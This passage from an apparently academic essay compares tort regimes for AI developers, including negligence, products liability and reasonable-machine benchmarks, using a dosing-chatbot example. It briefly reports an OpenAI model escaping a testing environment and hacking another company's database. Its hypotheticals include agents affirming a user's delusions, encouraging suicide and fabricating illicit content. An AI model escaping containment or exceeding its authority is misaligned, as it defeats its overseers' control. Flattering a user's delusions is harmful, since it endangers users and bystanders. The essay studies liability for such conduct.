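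Ramakrishnan predicts nearly the opposite, that fear of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. Both effects are plausible, since a record of known errors helps prevent harm but is also evidence against whoever compiled it. *Barker* gives somewhat more support to Sharkey's view, because a developer that has to prove its design reasonable will struggle to do so without test results.

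For residual errors, Sharkey's approach leads back to the risk-utility test. She describes the purpose of products liability as making producers take the precautions that are worth their cost. By that measure, the developer has nothing more to do once the checking model is in place, because nobody can cheaply avoid the last five injuries. The remaining argument for compensating those injuries is loss spreading, at five cents an answer. Courts have accepted that argument for exploding bottles but mostly not for designs.

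Products liability also has gaps that no definition of defect can close, because it applies only to those who sell or distribute products. Ramakrishnan names several activities that fit this limit badly, including the storage of model weights, which thieves might steal, and a developer's internal use of its own model. A person injured by a system that its developer never put on the market would ordinarily have to sue in negligence.

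## How negligence law judges the developer's conduct

In a negligence case, jurors judge what the developer did, and the model's behavior matters mainly as evidence of that. Ramakrishnan uses California's standard jury instructions to contrast this with a design-defect case, in which jurors weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks and consider what a safer design would have cost. In a negligence case, they decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. An AI developer's relevant conduct includes how it tested the model, when and to whom it released it, how it monitored it for problems afterward and how well it protected its weights from theft.

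Suppose the dosing system tends to give adult doses for small children, and the developer released it after a week of testing that included no questions about children. An injured child's parents can complain about the testing itself under negligence, but under products liability they would have to turn this into a complaint about the design, and it is unclear what the alternative design would be. Pretraining is an automated search by trial and error, so the weights are, in Ramakrishnan's words, "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that some complaints do concern design, such as one about standing instructions for a model to put great weight on pleasing the user. But he thinks asking jurors about an alternative design is at best a roundabout way of asking whether the developer tested enough.

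He makes a similar point about monitoring. A developer might use software to flag suspicious exchanges and employees to review them, and the number of reviewers it needs depends on how good the software is. Jurors in a negligence case can consider the software and the reviewers together, while a design-defect claim covers only the software.

Sharkey has argued that a developer's choices about training data and testing can support a products liability claim too. Ramakrishnan agrees, but expects the emphasis on design to distort how jurors treat those choices. This prediction rests on the wording of jury instructions rather than on studies of how jurors reason. In many states the plaintiff can bring negligence and products liability claims together, which reduces the problem but may not remove it, because courts sometimes require the two verdicts to agree. In 1998 a California appeals court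 held that if the design of General Motors' Blazer was not defective, the company could not have designed it negligently.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known definition of reasonable care is a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

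$$B < P \times L$$

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. In the dosing example, the checking model costs $11 million a year, so B is 11 cents per question. It would prevent 15 injuries in 100 million questions, so P is 0.00000015. L is $1 million, which makes P times L 15 cents. Because this is more than B, a developer that leaves out the checking model is negligent. The further measure costs 12 cents per question and prevents 4 cents' worth of harm, so a careful developer may leave it out.

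The risk-utility test led to the same results as negligence because it too compares the cost of a missing precaution with the harm it would prevent. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, complains that the idea that design-defect liability is strict persists even though scholars have repeatedly refuted it.

The tests can still give different results, because negligence, unlike the hindsight rule in *Barker*, counts only what the developer knew or should have known. What it should have known can include facts that testing would have revealed. Suppose that before release the developer thought it equally likely that the checking model would prevent 5 injuries a year or 15. On average it would prevent $10 million of harm, which does not justify spending $11 million. Suppose also that a $1 million trial would have revealed the true number. If the number was 15, installing the checking model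 would have produced a net gain of $4 million in the first year alone. If it was 5, the developer would still have left the model out. The trial was therefore worth $2 million on average, twice its cost. A jury could find the developer careless for not running the trial, even if it excused the decision to leave out the checking model on the information the developer had.

The burden in Hand's formula also includes benefits that other people would lose. Ramakrishnan's main example is a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. Criminals can use it to break into computer systems, and the systems' owners can use it to find and repair the same weaknesses first. Once many such models are available, releasing one more might help the defenders more than the attackers. A judge or jury applying negligence can take that into account. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the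 attacks and receive nothing for those its model helped stop, so it might withhold a model that does more good than harm.

### Industry custom and the professional standard

California's instruction to jurors contains no formula. Lawyers on both sides will tell them what other developers do. In ordinary negligence, such custom is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also by Judge Hand. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the weather reports. Few tugs had radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A dosing developer therefore can't defend itself merely by proving that none of its competitors uses a checking model.

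It could do so under the professional standard of care, which applies to doctors and lawyers. Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that jurors applying this standard may decide only whether a professional departed from customary practice in the field, not whether that practice was unreasonable. If no developer used a checking model, leaving one out would be customary, and patients would have no claim even for the 15 avoidable injuries.

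Ramakrishnan reports that Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), suggests a professional standard of care for AI developers, modeled on medical malpractice. He lists Choi as making the same suggestion, but Choi's conclusion is more conditional. Choi would treat an occupation as a profession if its members must rely on subjective judgment, that judgment carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and society cannot do without the service. The second condition fits AI well, since some harmful errors will occur whatever the developer does. Choi doubts the other two because AI services had not become essential by 2024 and deep learning methods seemed likely to bring experts closer to agreement than conventional programming had. Choi therefore favors strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply the professional standard to the parts of the work on which experts still disagree and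 ordinary reasonable care to the rest.

The case for deferring to custom is weaker for AI than for medicine. A few companies dominate development of the most capable models, so "customary practice" could mean whatever a handful of competitors under the same commercial pressure choose to do. Legislatures could instead hold developers to the standard set by the most careful company. Ramakrishnan suggests that they might impose extra damages on a developer, and make its directors personally liable, if it causes a catastrophe that a specific precaution might have averted and at least one comparable developer was using that precaution.

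Technical standards could give jurors a firmer benchmark than custom, but only if they are specific. Choi describes the leading American effort, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), as voluntary, very broad and largely undetermined. The agency itself says the framework is not a checklist. A developer could follow all of it and still not know how many pediatric questions to test or what error rate is acceptable. Compliance shows that the developer thought about risk, which is relevant to care, but it does little to establish whether the developer should have installed a checking model.

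### Harm from models that nobody sold

Part of Ramakrishnan's case for negligence concerns a developer's incentives when a disaster would bankrupt it. The rest is mostly that negligence covers conduct that products liability does not, including several of the most dangerous things a developer can do with a model, because they involve no sale or distribution.

The clearest example is theft. If a developer guards its weights badly and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people, the developer has not distributed anything, but the general duty of care still applies and can include guarding against other people's crimes. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Florida held that an organization that possessed anthrax owed such a duty to people a thief might kill with it. Courts sometimes refuse to hold defendants liable for other people's crimes, but Ramakrishnan finds that they often allow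 the claim when someone has stolen a dangerous thing and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. The same reasoning covers weights in transit. OpenAI staff have carried one model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards.

Products liability also does not cover a developer that lends an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking who works there. The model may be as safe as its design allows, so the complaint is about the developer's decision to trust the tester with it.

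Developers' internal use of their own models may matter most. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. Ramakrishnan gives a more ordinary example, in which a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The agent tells a man that his psychotic delusions about his brother are true, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no products liability claim because the developer never put the agent on the market, but he can sue for negligence.

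Open release, in which a developer lets anyone download the weights, falls in between. If the developer did it for commercial advantage, such as increasing demand for its other products, a court might treat it as commercial distribution. Without that kind of motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply.

Courts could extend products liability to these cases by treating release without a commercial motive as distribution. But everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product, including those who merely pass it on. A hobbyist who downloaded a free model and built a small public program on it could therefore be liable for the model's defects along with its developer. Courts would then need an exception for hobbyists, and probably more exceptions later.

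Negligence also protects bystanders more directly. In a 1998 case about fertilizer that a criminal had made into a bomb, a federal appeals court rejected the products liability claim because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect, and the victims' expectations did not count. Under negligence, the duty extends to anyone the activity might foreseeably injure. The court would have had to consider the risk to the people the explosion injured, though not necessarily hold the fertilizer maker liable.

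This part of Ramakrishnan's argument convincingly shows that courts need negligence for these cases, but it does not rule out also applying products liability to a chatbot that a company sells to the public. He accepts that the case for adding products liability is stronger than that for the other alternatives to negligence.

### Losses without physical injury

Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, a large gap that Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black hole." In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. The lender recovered nothing because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. In 2011, a New Jersey court held that a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians had no duty to avoid distressing them.

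By the same logic, a developer could carelessly release a chatbot that traumatizes a child with sexual messages and owe the child nothing. Ramakrishnan compares the developer of a fraudulent sales agent to a stock trader whose escaped parrot talks about the market. A listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim, and existing doctrine does not distinguish the fraudulent AI agent from the parrot.

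A general duty to avoid financial or emotional harm would be too broad. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, but a developer should not have to pay damages for retiring a product. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that act in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same, such as fraud or the outrageous infliction of emotional distress. Intentional tort and criminal law would determine which losses count, but the developer would still be liable only if it had been careless.

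He supports the proposal with a recent decision of New York's highest court. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), an employee of an investment bank defrauded an outsider. The majority allowed a claim against the bank for careless supervision, stressing that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A dissenting judge pointed out that the loss was purely financial. A developer arguably has even more responsibility for its agent than the bank had for its employee, because it made the agent rather than hiring it. He also points to the promises that many developers have made to governments to guard against such behavior.

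The proposal would help victims of conduct that resembles wrongdoing, but many AI errors do not resemble it. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a tax deadline and the user pays a $50,000 penalty, there is no deceit, so a court could not borrow from the law of deceit. Unless the court finds a special relationship between the user and the developer, the user probably recovers nothing, even if a cheap precaution would have prevented the error. Ramakrishnan also raises the possibility of borrowing from contract law for agents that make offers their owners never intended, but that would not cover the tax answer either.

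### Inferring carelessness from the error

The other gap is the cost of proving breach. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behavior, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, could usually find evidence of carelessness if they could afford to search for it. But experts are hard to find because many people who understand these models have worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testing groups depend on the developers for access.

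His remedy is a behavioral malfunction doctrine. If the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case would go to the jury, which could find the developer careless without any further evidence of what it had done wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care. He offers several definitions of a malfunction:

- behavior that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it
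- behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people
- behavior that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model, or intentions that it was careless not to have

The final clause of the last definition mostly prevents it from bringing back Geistfeld's perfection tax. A developer that instructs its system never to recommend an overdose would create evidence against itself whenever the system did so, but it would be no better off leaving out such an obvious instruction, because the omission would be careless.

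The doctrine extends an old rule of negligence, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which comes from the case of the falling flour barrel. Casey had already proposed applying that rule to robots, to answer the worry that nobody could find the faulty line among millions of lines of software. Casey begins with a crash in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company, started to change lanes at 12 miles an hour, then changed course and hit Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey thinks this was probably the first such accusation in an American court filing.

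Casey argues that such cases are easier to resolve than they look. A self-driving car must sense its surroundings to drive, so it records a crash in far more detail than witnesses could. Investigators can use the recording to decide who was at fault without reading the software. Between 2014 and September 2018, companies reported at least 120 accidents involving self-driving cars in California, 86 of them while the car was driving itself. According to Casey, investigators assigned fault in every one, and the automated system was at fault in only two of the 86. If the recording shows no carelessness by a human, jurors may infer that the machine was at fault, and the manufacturer can respond with evidence of its own.

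These figures are old and come mostly from the decisions of police and other officials, not courts. Casey also warns against judging a machine as though it had human eyes. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg at night in 2018, the local police chief, relying on poor dashcam video, said she had come out of the shadows. A car with radar and laser sensors should not need daylight to detect a pedestrian.

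A chatbot's records are in one way better than a car's, since they can contain every word of the exchange. But a crash recording is informative largely because traffic rules define what each driver should have done. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, the record proves the error, and there is seldom a second party to blame, like the other driver in a crash, so the remaining dispute is over whether the developer was careless.

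Under the Third Restatement's version of *res ipsa*, the accident must be of a type that ordinarily happens because a class of actors was negligent, so the inference is more reliable when negligence is common among developers. In the dosing example, as with the malfunction doctrine in products liability, the inference is usually right as long as developers leave out the checking model and always wrong once they all use it. Ramakrishnan considers egregious behavior a powerful sign of negligence, which is plausible when a model encourages a teenager's suicide over many conversations but less plausible when it gives a single bizarre answer out of 100 million. In the latter case, a developer should be able to rebut the inference by showing its tests and its checking model, but jurors who have just read the answer may not be receptive. If they usually aren't, the doctrine will in practice work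 as strict liability for shocking errors.

### Opacity and proof of causation

Other scholars doubt that negligence can work at all for systems that nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan identifies Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin as the most influential of them. In 2019, they predicted that trials over automated vehicles would become expensive disputes about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have never needed to understand a mechanism completely to judge the people responsible for it. In cases about ordinary cars, he says, courts look at the maker's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall death rate. They also judge drivers' errors without a neuroscientific account of the driver's brain.

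This reply works well for breach, because jurors can decide that a week of testing was too short without knowing what any of the weights do. It works less well for causation, because the plaintiff must connect her injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. Ramakrishnan attributes this objection to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability. Even if a developer was careless to skip a round of tests, the plaintiff must show that the tests would have prevented her injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the problem and delayed the release. That may be impossible with an opaque model.

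Courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the user would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. In 1962 another federal court awarded full damages because a captain had not turned back to look for a sailor lost overboard, even though no one had seen the sailor for more than five hours.

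Relaxing the rules for proving causation lets patients recover, but it can also make the developer pay too much. Suppose the checking model that would catch only 8 of the 20 dosing errors costs $5 million a year. Leaving it out is careless, but no patient can prove causation from statistics alone, so the developer pays nothing. Under Calabresi's rule, a jury could find for all 20 patients, and the developer would pay $20 million. If the parties can run the stored answers through the checker, they can identify the eight errors it would have caught, and the developer pays only for those.

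That works for filters and checking models, but it can't show what the developer would have done with results from tests it never ran. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it also keeps no record of what people do with them, so the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attackers used.

### Harm that nobody could foresee or prevent

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and a developer might argue that it could not have foreseen a particular answer from a system that can produce almost any text. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) gives the most pessimistic account of this problem, though it concerns the people who use AI tools rather than the companies that make them. A doctor may use such a tool because it finds patterns that people miss. When it recommends something odd, she often can't tell whether it has made a mistake or found a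 pattern she missed. More care would not help, so she is not negligent. Selbst fears that AI could reduce injuries but leave the remaining victims without a claim, because errors would become "statistical certainties" rather than somebody's fault.

A developer can measure how often its system's answers on a subject are wrong and what kind of injury follows. Negligence law does not usually require anyone to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. A developer that knows its system will give some wrong doses can foresee that some patients will suffer overdoses.

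*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, goes further and argues that opacity results from developers' choices, because they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making models people can understand. It proposes that judges recognize a general duty of care toward people injured by autonomous agents, without examining in each case how foreseeable the harm was. The jury would still consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote a consequence. This division between judge and jury is sensible, and it does not depend on the claim about opacity, which is doubtful because nobody has shown how to build an equally capable general-purpose model whose workings people can fully follow.

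Weil's remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, is that some harmful behavior emerges in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company violates its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, made a similar point about cricket in 1951, saying that people should not play on a particular ground if they cannot do so without substantial risk to others.

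That answers Weil where the developer should not have released the model, but it does not apply to the dosing system with its checking model. That system injures one person per 20 million questions, while human advisers injure one per 2 million, so withholding it would probably lead to more injuries. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. The dosing system's developer could truthfully argue the same against each of the five patients still injured every year, and under negligence it should win.

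## Proposals to compare an AI system with a reasonable person or machine

Several scholars would judge the AI system's own performance instead of the developer's precautions. Their proposals amount to a reasonable-machine benchmark, which compares the system with people, other systems or both. In the dosing example, the court would need to know how often human advisers or rival systems get the same questions wrong, but no longer what the checking model costs. The proposals differ on whom or what to compare the system with, whether to compare a single answer or a whole record, and what legal effect passing should have.

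### Judging the machine's act

Oscar Nilsson's claim, which alleged that a General Motors car had itself driven negligently, roughly matches the proposal in *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018). Abbott compares three accidents. A crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. A crane tips over although its operator was careful. A computer running a crane makes the same misjudgment as the human operator, with the same result. Current law treats the computer's mistake like the tipping crane, because both involve a defective product. Abbott would treat it like the human operator's mistake, because the computer was doing a worker's job.

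To be judged under negligence, the maker must prove that its machine is more likely than not safer on average than a person. Otherwise it stays strictly liable. If a carmaker predicts one death per 200 million miles and plaintiffs show that its cars killed one person per 50 million miles, the court goes back to strict liability. Once the maker has proved its case, the court asks whether the machine's act fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and ignores how carefully the maker designed the machine. If diagnostic software outperforms doctors overall but is poor at detecting lung cancer, its supplier qualifies for the negligence test but will probably still be liable for missing a tumor that a doctor should have seen.

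Abbott's main argument is that strict liability discourages businesses from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose a human driver kills one person per 100 million miles and a computer kills one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, together they kill 110 people. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the deaths to 101, but replacing the human with another ordinary computer would reduce them to 20. In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott generalizes this into a principle of "AI legal neutrality", under which the law should not discriminate between human and AI behavior.

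The dosing system would qualify, since it injures 0.2 people per million answers, compared with 0.5 for human advisers. But a careful pharmacist does not recommend ten times the maximum dose of a common painkiller, so the developer would owe damages for that answer even if no reasonable precaution could have prevented it. The law already treats people this way, in that a pharmacist who misplaces one decimal point in thirty years is considered careless on that occasion.

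Abbott's negligence rule may be harsher than the risk-utility test for residual errors, although Abbott presents negligence as the milder rule. Under the risk-utility test, the developer would not be liable for the five injuries that remain once the checking model is in place. If a careful adviser would have avoided all 20 errors, Abbott's rule costs the developer $20 million a year without the checking model and $16 million with it, so the developer has a reason to install the model. The rule can also be too lenient. If a patient never mentions her kidney disease and a careful adviser would not have asked, the developer owes nothing, even if the checking model would have caught the error at little cost.

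Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would also judge people against machines. Suppose a driver going 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if a careful person could not have stopped in time. People could still drive, but at their own risk. The rule would not apply if no machine was available to the driver or one cost too much. Eventually courts would compare machines with one another, such as a self-driving Audi with self-driving Volvos. Abbott leaves open whether the standard should then be the customary, average or safest technology.

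He expects it to be fairly easy to establish what a computer would have done, because computers are more predictable than people. That is reasonable for braking distances, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. If a court put the patient's question to a rival system 1,000 times and got 990 correct answers, it would know the system's error rate but not what that system "would have done". The court would then have to decide whether a reasonable machine may be wrong 1% of the time.

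The same concern about unequal treatment motivates *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021). Chagal-Feferkorn had earlier pointed out that very different tort rules apply to a wrong diagnosis depending on whether it comes from a doctor or a medical algorithm, which can produce anomalies when people and algorithms interact. The 2021 article concludes that reasonableness generally fits self-learning algorithms, and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. For example, when a dose is checked, a court could expect a program to look up every known drug interaction every time, because it can do so in a second, but might forgive a nurse who did not do so in an emergency. However, a chatbot may know only what someone has typed, so it may miss that the patient is a small child, which a nurse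 can see.

### Judging the whole record

A court could instead look only at how often the system causes harm. Ramakrishnan cites Geistfeld's 2017 work on automated vehicles as the products liability version of this approach. Geistfeld reasons that one operating system in effect drives every car in a fleet, so a crash should be judged by the fleet's performance, whatever the circumstances of that crash. The maker would meet its duty to design the system safely if premarket testing showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the yearly cost of insuring the car, a far more informative warning than a notice that the system can make mistakes. The maker would still be strictly liable for broken hardware and programming errors.

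A chatbot resembles Geistfeld's fleet in that the same weights produce the answers for every user. The dosing system would pass his test even without the checking model, because its injury rate is less than half that of human advisers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". These principles affect which vehicles may drive themselves on British roads, but they do not decide individual claims. An earlier statute generally makes the insurer pay those first.

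Careful drivers are a more demanding standard than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) makes the same point about tort law, where the reasonable person does not text while driving even though the average person may occasionally do so. The choice between these standards could decide the dosing case. Suppose carelessness accounts for 20 of the 25 injuries that human advisers cause each year. Careful advisers would then injure 0.1 people per million answers. The dosing system, at 0.2, would be twice as dangerous as careful advisers, but with the checking model it would be twice as safe.

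Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, rejects a purely human standard because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing an AI system only with other AI systems is often impossible because too few exist. Diamantis therefore combines the two. Under this standard, an AI system is negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same type of conduct. For cars, the measure would be accidents per mile driven. Diamantis claims that the rule works even when few comparable systems exist, encourages companies to release all and only the systems that make people safer overall, and becomes stricter as AI improves and spreads.

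A company pays for the accidents its system causes if the system fails this test, and for none of them if it passes. In a 2024 interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Corporate Crime Reporter asked whether a company would escape liability even when its car malfunctions and kills someone. Diamantis replied that it would, as long as the AI causes fewer accidents than the baseline. Under Abbott's rule, the victim's family could still win by showing that a reasonable driver would have avoided the crash.

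### The combined rate in the dosing example

The following table applies Diamantis's rule to the dosing system without its checking model, first with only human advisers in the comparison and then with a rival system that uses a checking model.

| Who answers | Questions a year | Injuries a year | Injuries per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing system without the checking model | 100 million | 20 | 0.2 |
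| Human advisers | 50 million | 25 | 0.5 |
| Combined, before the rival enters | 150 million | 45 | 0.3 |
| Rival system with a checking model | 200 million | 10 | 0.05 |
| Combined, after the rival enters | 350 million | 55 | about 0.16 |

Before the rival enters, the dosing system's injury rate is below the combined rate, so it passes the test. Its developer saves $11 million a year by leaving out the checking model, and none of the 20 victims is compensated, including the 15 whose injuries the model would have prevented at a reasonable cost. After the rival enters, the combined rate falls to about 0.16 and the dosing system fails. The developer now owes $20 million a year unless it spends $11 million on the checking model. With that model, the system would injure 0.05 people per million and pass the test, and the developer would owe nothing for the remaining five injuries.

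The dosing system's own record is part of the combined rate, but this makes no difference to whether it passes. Let I be the number of injuries and Q the number of questions, for the AI system and for everyone else:

$$\frac{I_{\mathrm{AI}}}{Q_{\mathrm{AI}}} > \frac{I_{\mathrm{AI}} + I_{\mathrm{others}}}{Q_{\mathrm{AI}} + Q_{\mathrm{others}}} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{I_{\mathrm{AI}}}{Q_{\mathrm{AI}}} > \frac{I_{\mathrm{others}}}{Q_{\mathrm{others}}}$$

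A combined rate always lies between the rates that go into it, so a system's rate exceeds the combined rate only if it exceeds the rate for everyone else. When there is only one AI system, everyone else is human, so the hybrid rule produces the same result as the purely human standard that Diamantis considers too low.

The rule becomes stricter only after other developers have improved their systems and won enough users. With the figures above, the dosing system starts to fail when the rival answers more than 100 million questions a year. A developer could therefore become negligent without changing its product, because a competitor gained users. The rule also gave the rival no reason to install its checking model, since a second system with 0.2 injuries per million would have passed too. If every developer leaves out such a model, they all pass indefinitely. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand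 refused to let the tugboat owners benefit from that kind of shared neglect.

The opposite mistake is possible once people stop giving this kind of advice. Suppose only two systems remain, both with the checking model, and one developer has also bought the further measure, although it costs more than the harm it prevents. That developer's system injures 0.01 people per million. The other system injures 0.05, so it fails, and its developer owes $5 million a year for residual errors although it took every precaution worth its cost. Unless all the remaining systems have the same rate, at least one must be worse than the combined rate.

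These results also weaken the claim that the rule encourages "all and only" the right releases. A system with 0.2 injuries per million prevents injuries if its users would otherwise ask a human adviser, but it fails the rule's test once a safer rival dominates the market. Even when the rule correctly encourages a release, it may not encourage a precaution that would make the system safer.

Chance also affects the result, because injuries are rare. After the rival enters, everyone except the dosing system has a combined rate of 0.14, so the dosing system passes in any year in which it injures 14 people or fewer. If injuries occur independently at an average of 20 a year, it will pass about one year in ten. A court could reduce the role of chance by using several years of data, but a developer may have replaced its model several times in that period.

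### What an average leaves out

Some AI errors differ in kind from human ones. Self-driving cars have driven into floodwater and through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. A human adviser might confuse two drugs with similar names, while a chatbot might invent a drug. A court that counts only injuries gives such strange errors no more weight than familiar ones. But if the court judges the act on its own, it will almost always find liability for a strange error, because no reasonable person would have made it.

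Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and that one should ask whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage. This is a better reason than strangeness alone to treat some errors more severely. Advice to take 5,000 tablets is bizarre but fairly harmless because nobody will follow it, whereas advice to take eight tablets instead of four looks plausible and could kill. Institutions have checks that catch many familiar mistakes, such as having a second nurse check certain doses. AI errors that these checks miss may be more dangerous than one would expect from their frequency.

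An average can also hide a higher injury rate in one group. Suppose that 10 million of the dosing system's questions concern children and that 8 of its 20 injuries come from those questions. Its rate for children is then 0.8 per million, which is worse than the human rate if advisers do equally well with patients of all ages. Under Diamantis's rule, the children's parents recover nothing if the court compares all dose questions together. Abbott considers a similar case, in which automated cars are safer overall but hit white cars more often. He accepts this result as long as there are fewer collisions in total and those with white cars are not unusually harmful. But he uses the overall record only to choose negligence as the test. The owner of a white car could still recover if a reasonable driver would have avoided the collision, and so could the parents if a careful adviser would have given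 the right dose.

Rare disasters are even harder to see in an average. Suppose the dosing system has a flaw that creates a 1% chance each year of sending the same wrong dose to many hospitals at once and injuring 500 people. The injury rate would be 0.2 per million in most years, with no sign of the flaw, and 5.2 in a disaster year. The long-run average would be 0.25, still half the human rate, so a court that measured the risk perfectly would find the system reasonable and the 500 victims would get nothing, even if the developer could have removed the flaw for $1 million a year, a fifth of the harm expected from it. If the court counts accidents, as Diamantis suggests for cars, it might also treat the whole disaster as one accident. Human advisers pose no equivalent risk, because thousands of them rarely make the same mistake on the same day.

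### Finding a comparison for a system with thousands of uses

These proposals suit cars unusually well because driving is a single activity, it can be measured in miles, and governments already collect crash data. In Corporate Crime Reporter, Diamantis expects legislation to come mainly from the states, partly because they hold much of the data. By contrast, no agency counts how many questions about doses people ask pharmacists or how many of the answers cause injuries.

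Ramakrishnan raises two objections, which he calls the baseline problem. The comparison with people becomes circular as people come to rely on the AI. If nearly all competent doctors use a certain model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate will be about the same as theirs because they repeat its errors. A patient whom it misdiagnoses could not show that it was worse than the profession. Adding other AI systems to the comparison, as Diamantis does, solves this only if enough people use different systems. A court could instead use doctors' record from before they had the model, but that standard would become less relevant every year.

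Ramakrishnan also objects that a general-purpose system often has no sensible comparison class. He imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns down the house, and a coding agent that is asked to recreate TikTok after a US ban and fills the new site with illicit pornographic material it has fabricated. No group of people does these jobs in a way that would supply an error rate. Comparing the system with other AI systems raises questions that he thinks have no principled answer, such as whether to include only those with the same architecture, computing power or kinds of tasks. If another company has added its own software to the model, it is unclear why that company's work should determine the standard for the original developer.

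The objection is strong for unusual tasks but weaker for common ones. A court can define a class of questions about medicine doses without deciding anything about model architectures, and it can use the developer's logs to count how many such questions the system received. The court should not pool everything a chatbot does, because a billion harmless answers about films would make almost any rate of overdoses look small.

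Narrower classes, however, soon have too little data. When no injury has occurred in n independent uses, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true injury rate is below about 3/n. To show that an AI system injures fewer than 0.5 people per million uses, a developer would need about 6 million uses without an injury. To show that the system meets Geistfeld's standard of twice the human level of safety, the developer would need 12 million. Millions of people may ask about common painkillers, but few ask about a rare drug for a child with kidney disease. For most of the thousands of things that a general-purpose system does, nobody will know whether it is safer than a person until long after its release.

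### Treating the AI system as an employee

Comparing an AI system with a reasonable person or machine can show whether it behaved badly, but the system can't pay damages. Abbott would hold suppliers liable under the usual rules of products liability. Ramakrishnan reports that others would use vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The developer or user would likewise be liable whenever the system did something that would be a tort if a person did it.

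This approach requires no statistical baseline for conduct that resembles intentional wrongdoing, such as hiring a hitman. It would also help victims whom negligence law now excludes. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to detain shoplifters, and the agent locks in an innocent customer. Courts generally recognize false imprisonment only as an intentional tort, so the customer has no negligence claim against a developer that failed to test the agent. If the law attributed the agent's act to the developer, she could recover.

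However, vicarious liability might not cover an AI agent that defrauds a stranger while buying party supplies for someone, because an employer is not liable for what an employee does on an errand unrelated to the job. It is also a poor fit when a developer has released a model's weights and someone else runs the model, because the model no longer acts for the developer.

Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that a developer's unreasonable conduct can make its model's behavior reasonable. He imagines a user who asks whether a certain mushroom is edible, is told that it is, and falls ill. If the model made the answer up, a court might call the model negligent. If the model took the answer from a bad database the developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. The user's injury is the same, and the developer's fault is plainer in the database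 case. In another example, a user reveals suicidal thoughts to one of a company's chatbots and a week later asks a different one about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot has no record of the earlier conversation and may have answered reasonably, but the company could have linked the two conversations.

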